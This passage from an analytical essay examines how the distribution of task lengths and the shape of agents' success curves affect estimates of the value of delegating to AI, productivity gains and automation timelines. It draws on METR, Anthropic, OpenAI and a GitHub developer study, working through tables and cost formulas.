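share of hours under x = Φ((log x − μ)/σ − σ)

In the example, tasks longer than exp(μ + σ²), or 9.5 hours, account for half of all hours. In the next table, the median stays at one hour and the tail changes.

| Distribution of human times | Share of tasks under 8 hours | Share of hours in those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 98% | 86% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 92% | 45% |
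| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 85% | 17% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 96% | 41% |

The Pareto distribution has a larger share of its tasks under eight hours than the log-normal with σ = 1.5, but those tasks account for a smaller share of its total hours because its few long tasks are much longer. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the share of hours is undefined.

Real agents don't succeed at everything below some length and fail at everything above it. With METR's success curve at β = 1 and the same log-normal tasks, these are the shares an agent would complete:

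| 50% time horizon | Share of tasks completed | Share of hours in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 82% | 47% |
| 40 hours | 94% | 74% |

Going from 8 hours to 40 adds 12 percentage points to the share of tasks and 27 to the share of hours. Someone who tracked only the share of tasks would see progress levelling off while most of the gain in the share of hours was still occurring.

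These calculations need a value for σ, and good data on it are scarce. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for the work in each of 100,000 conversations. The estimates averaged 1.4 hours overall, about 2 hours for management tasks, and under half an hour for some manual occupations.

Anthropic checked Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual time. The correlation between the logarithms of estimated and actual times was 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. This compression affects the share of hours in long tasks more than it affects the average. If the true σ were 1.5 and compression halved it, tasks over eight hours would appear to contain 2% of all hours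 instead of 55%. The sample also includes only work that people brought to a chatbot, and they seldom bring a five-day report in a single conversation.

### The cost of delegating a task

Let w be a person's hourly cost, t the task's human time and p the agent's chance of success. The agent's own spending is a, and checking its work costs v. If the check catches every failure and a person then does the failed task from scratch,

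cost of delegating = a + v + (1 − p) × w × t

Doing the task by hand costs w × t, so delegation saves

p × w × t − a − v

Over many tasks, the average saving depends on the average of p × t, the success rate multiplied by the task length, so success on a 16-hour task counts 16 times as much as success on a one-hour task.

An agent with a higher success rate can therefore save less money than one with a lower rate. Suppose there are eight one-hour tasks and two 16-hour tasks, 40 hours in all, and a person costs $100 an hour. Agent A fails two of the short tasks, and Agent B fails one of the long ones. Running either agent on the whole set costs $200, and checking its work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the tasks.

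| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 90% |
| Agent spending | $200 | $200 |
| Checking | $400 | $400 |
| Redoing failed tasks | $200 | $1,600 |
| Total | $800 | $2,200 |
| Saving against $4,000 by hand | $3,200 | $1,800 |

B's pattern is more realistic because agents usually fail on longer tasks. If a developer improved an agent only on short tasks, its success rate would rise faster than its savings.

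An undetected failure costs more than redoing the work. If it does 50 times as much damage as the task would have cost by hand, an unchecked agent is worth using only when p is above 98%, even if it runs for free. METR uses the same threshold in its January note for some hard-to-verify tasks that require reliability, and warns that a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate every task under X hours. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are probably more complicated, so each takes a person longer to fix.

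### Is there a reliability wall?

According to an argument from early 2026, agents face a reliability wall, a task length beyond which they cost more than people however cheap computing becomes. In this model, the user restarts the agent until a run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, this takes 1/p runs on average, so each success costs (a + v)/p, where a is the cost of the agent's steps in one run and v is the cost of checking the result. In the base case, for each hour the task would take a person, a is $17.60 and v is $30, the cost of a 12-minute review by someone paid $150 an hour. The agent is then cheaper than a person only while p is above 32%. Even if computing were free, p would have to exceed 20%.

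The table adds METR's log-logistic curve to the argument's comparison of a constant hazard with a Weibull curve at κ = 0.7, a value in the range that Hamilton found for leading models. The 50% horizon is 5 hours in every row.

| Success curve | Longest task worth delegating | Cost of a successful 40-hour task | Cost of a successful 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.3 hours | $487,000 | $250 million |
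| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 10.3 hours | $37,200 | $476,000 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 10.8 hours | $17,100 | $65,000 |
| A person | – | $6,000 | $12,000 |

The limit exists under these assumptions, at about twice the horizon for all three curves. How steeply costs rise beyond it depends almost entirely on the tail of the success curve, where there are few measurements.

A user can avoid those costs by handing the task to a person after one failed run. For an 80-hour task, the failed run and its review cost $3,808, so the total is at most $15,808 whichever curve is right. The wall still limits which tasks are worth delegating, but misjudging where it lies wastes 32% of the human cost rather than millions of dollars.

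Hidden difficulty also undermines the formula, because restarting doesn't help with tasks the agent never solves. If the agent always solves the rest, the best policy is to try each task once.

Another claim was that scaling up current models won't change κ, because it reflects their architecture, which doesn't let them learn during a task as people do. Hamilton's κ did stay about the same as models improved, but it describes success across different tasks, so we can't tell from it whether agents learn during a task. Every model in METR's data attempted much the same tasks, and differences between those tasks could by themselves keep κ steady.

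The forecast built on this argument has proved too low. It started from a 5-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumed a doubling every seven months, which gave a 40-hour horizon in November 2027. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by November 2026 reported horizons had reached about a work week. With a 40-hour horizon and κ = 0.7, the same formula gives a limit of 82 hours.

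### Productivity estimates

Anthropic's 2025 estimate was that the AI models of the time could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year if the whole economy adopted them over ten years. The calculation takes the following steps:

1. Group conversations by the kinds of work in O*NET, a database of US occupations, and take the median time with AI and without it for each kind.
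2. Calculate the gain as the logarithm of the ratio between the two times. Kinds of work that didn't appear in the sample get a gain of zero.
3. Weight each gain by the share of time that workers in the occupation spend on that kind of work, and by the occupation's share of all wages.
4. Add the results and spread the total over ten years.

The weights in step 3 count hours, so kinds of work that take more time count for more. Within each kind, however, the median doesn't reflect how long the longest instances take. Suppose nine reports take an hour each and a tenth takes 31 hours. AI cuts the short ones to 12 minutes each and doesn't help with the long one. The median falls by 80%, but the total falls only from 40 hours to 32.8, or 18%. Anthropic acknowledges that its method assumes the estimates are reliable averages across all instances of a task.

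A heavier tail would lower the estimate if AI helps less with long instances, as in this example, and raise it if AI helps more with them. Counting the time people spend outside the conversation can only lower the estimate. Anthropic found that AI cut the average task from about 90 minutes to 18. If checking the result took another 18 minutes that the transcript doesn't show, the logarithmic gain would fall from 1.61 to 0.92. The same proportional reduction on every task would lower the 1.8 points to about 1.

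Anthropic (2026) added success rates in its January Economic Index report, using conversations from November 2025. According to The Decoder, this roughly halved the productivity estimate. Through the API, which programs use to send requests to Claude, the success rate fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to 50% at 3.5 hours and 45% on tasks over five hours. On Claude.ai, where people can correct the model as they go, Anthropic put the 50% point at about 19 hours.

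Success fell much more slowly with task length in the Claude API data than in METR's tests. If the API tasks under an hour typically take half an hour, β is about 0.2, compared with mostly 0.8 to 1 in METR's tests. Selection could explain much of the difference, because people probably give Claude only the long tasks they expect it to complete. If so, applying the 45% success rate to all long tasks would be too optimistic.

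Multiplying by an average success rate doesn't correct for length either. In the example of the ten reports, the success rate is 90%, and multiplying the median saving by it gives 72%, still four times the true 18%. The forecaster needs the success rate and time saved for each length of task, weighted by hours.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with AI for each person and each day, a ratio that one can calculate from totals. If all ten reports fell in the same period, dividing the totals would give a factor of 1.2, while the median report gives a factor of 5.

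Selection also affects experiments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up, so the measured speedup was probably too low. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

### Timeline models

Forecasts of when AI will automate software work or AI research often extrapolate the 50% time horizon. METR's original forecast extended a straight line on a logarithmic scale and reached 167 hours, or one working month, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours after 2.1 more doublings. That would happen in mid-2027 at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2028 at a long-run pace of 6.5 months.

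The 50% horizon is a single point in the middle of the success curve, so a heavier tail on either side needn't move it. The tail matters when a job requires higher reliability. If the curve keeps its shape as the horizon grows, these are the delays between a 50% chance on month-long tasks and a higher one:

| Success required | Curve | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 6.5 months each |
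|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Log-logistic, β = 1 | 2.0 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 80% | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 2.7 | 10 months | 18 months |
| 99% | Log-logistic, β = 1 | 6.6 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99% | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 10.2 | 37 months | 66 months |

Changes in the doubling time can matter even more. In its note, METR says there is a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, which would require growth to become faster than exponential at some point. The AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI timelines, has a parameter for how the doubling time changes. According to METR, varying it alone moves the forecast arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

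If the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 23 months. They take 36 months if every doubling takes 3.6 months, and 57 months if each takes 10% longer than the one before. The horizons measured so far are hardly enough to tell these cases apart.

Even a correct forecast of when agents will reach a month-long horizon is weak evidence of how much work they will take over, because METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most month-long work involves other people. The note raises the question of whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with no feedback. Results on METR's tasks can't answer this question because the tasks included no conversations with a person. Converting a horizon into a research speedup would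 also require measuring how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them and checking their output.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has data on tasks that its researchers actually delegate. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed without any. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

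| Human time | March | October | Human hours saved per delegated task in October, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.4 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.1 |

The last column is the October success rate multiplied by the midpoint of each range. Agents fail more often on the longer tasks but save more time on them per attempt. For a three-hour task, delegation is worthwhile if the agent's spending and the checking are together worth less than 83 minutes of a researcher's time. In March the limit was 41 minutes. These figures exclude the time researchers save when an agent finishes a task with some help.

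OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If those were the only two kinds of task, an increase in monitoring's share of tasks from 0% to 39% would raise the average success rate from 25% to 46% even if the agents did not improve.

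Researchers evidently value the agents more than one might expect from a success rate below one half. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a hypothetical survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. The measure weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI. Forecasting work requires this weighting. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

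If agents took over a share s of all hours and nothing else changed, output per person would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), or 1.35 for a share of 26%. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The two figures measure different quantities, but the gap between them illustrates that agents can also speed up work that people still lead.

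### More code, few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, relative to using no AI tools.

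| Measure | Activity after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If x is coding output, y is human effort at the next stage and the two have equal weight,

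output = ((x⁻³ + y⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Raising x to 2.8 while y stays at 1 raises output by 24%. Raising x without limit adds only two more points.

A bottleneck in slow tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose writing code takes 36 of the 100 hours behind each release, and review, testing and decisions take the other 64. Writing the code 2.8 times as fast cuts the total to 77 hours, which allows 30% more releases in the same time. Those 64 hours might consist of a few long tasks, such as finding out why a new version fails for some customers.

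But the study counts commits and releases, not the hours people spend at each stage. If AI tools led developers to split their work into commits less than half as large, commits would rise 2.8-fold while the work completed rose only 1.3-fold, even without a bottleneck. Teams that release on a fixed schedule may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Some of the extra code may be for projects that nobody intends to finish.

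Demand may be another limit. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after launch did not, and a growing share failed to reach a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users haven't found them yet. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use. Showing that slow tasks are a bottleneck would require records of how long work waits and how long people work at each stage, before and after adoption.

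### When averages are enough

An employer who delegates thousands of tasks can rely on the average saving per task instead of predicting each result, provided the average weights success by hours and includes the cost of checking. If human times are log-normal with σ = 1.5, a random sample of 1,000 tasks estimates the mean human time to within about 9% (one standard error). If they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, the variance is infinite, so the sample mean has no finite standard error.

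Averages work even better when detecting failures costs little and people can split the work. For example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon might attempt an 80-hour project, restarting until it succeeds. At the same prices as before, a person would charge $12,000 for the project.

| Success curve | One 80-hour task | Eight separately checked 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | $15,200 | $4,500 |
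| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | $11,700 | $5,000 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | $11,400 | $4,800 |

Splitting the project cuts the cost by more than half, and the choice of curve almost stops mattering, because a failure now wastes ten hours' worth of work instead of 80. This is a strong argument against forecasts that treat the tail as decisive. Software with good automated tests often meets both conditions.

The calculation assumes that each piece is as easy as a separate 10-hour task and that combining the pieces takes no work. Neither assumption holds for work such as debugging a complex system. If the longest tasks in an occupation are mostly like this, splitting them removes failures on short and medium tasks but leaves the hours in the tail almost unchanged.
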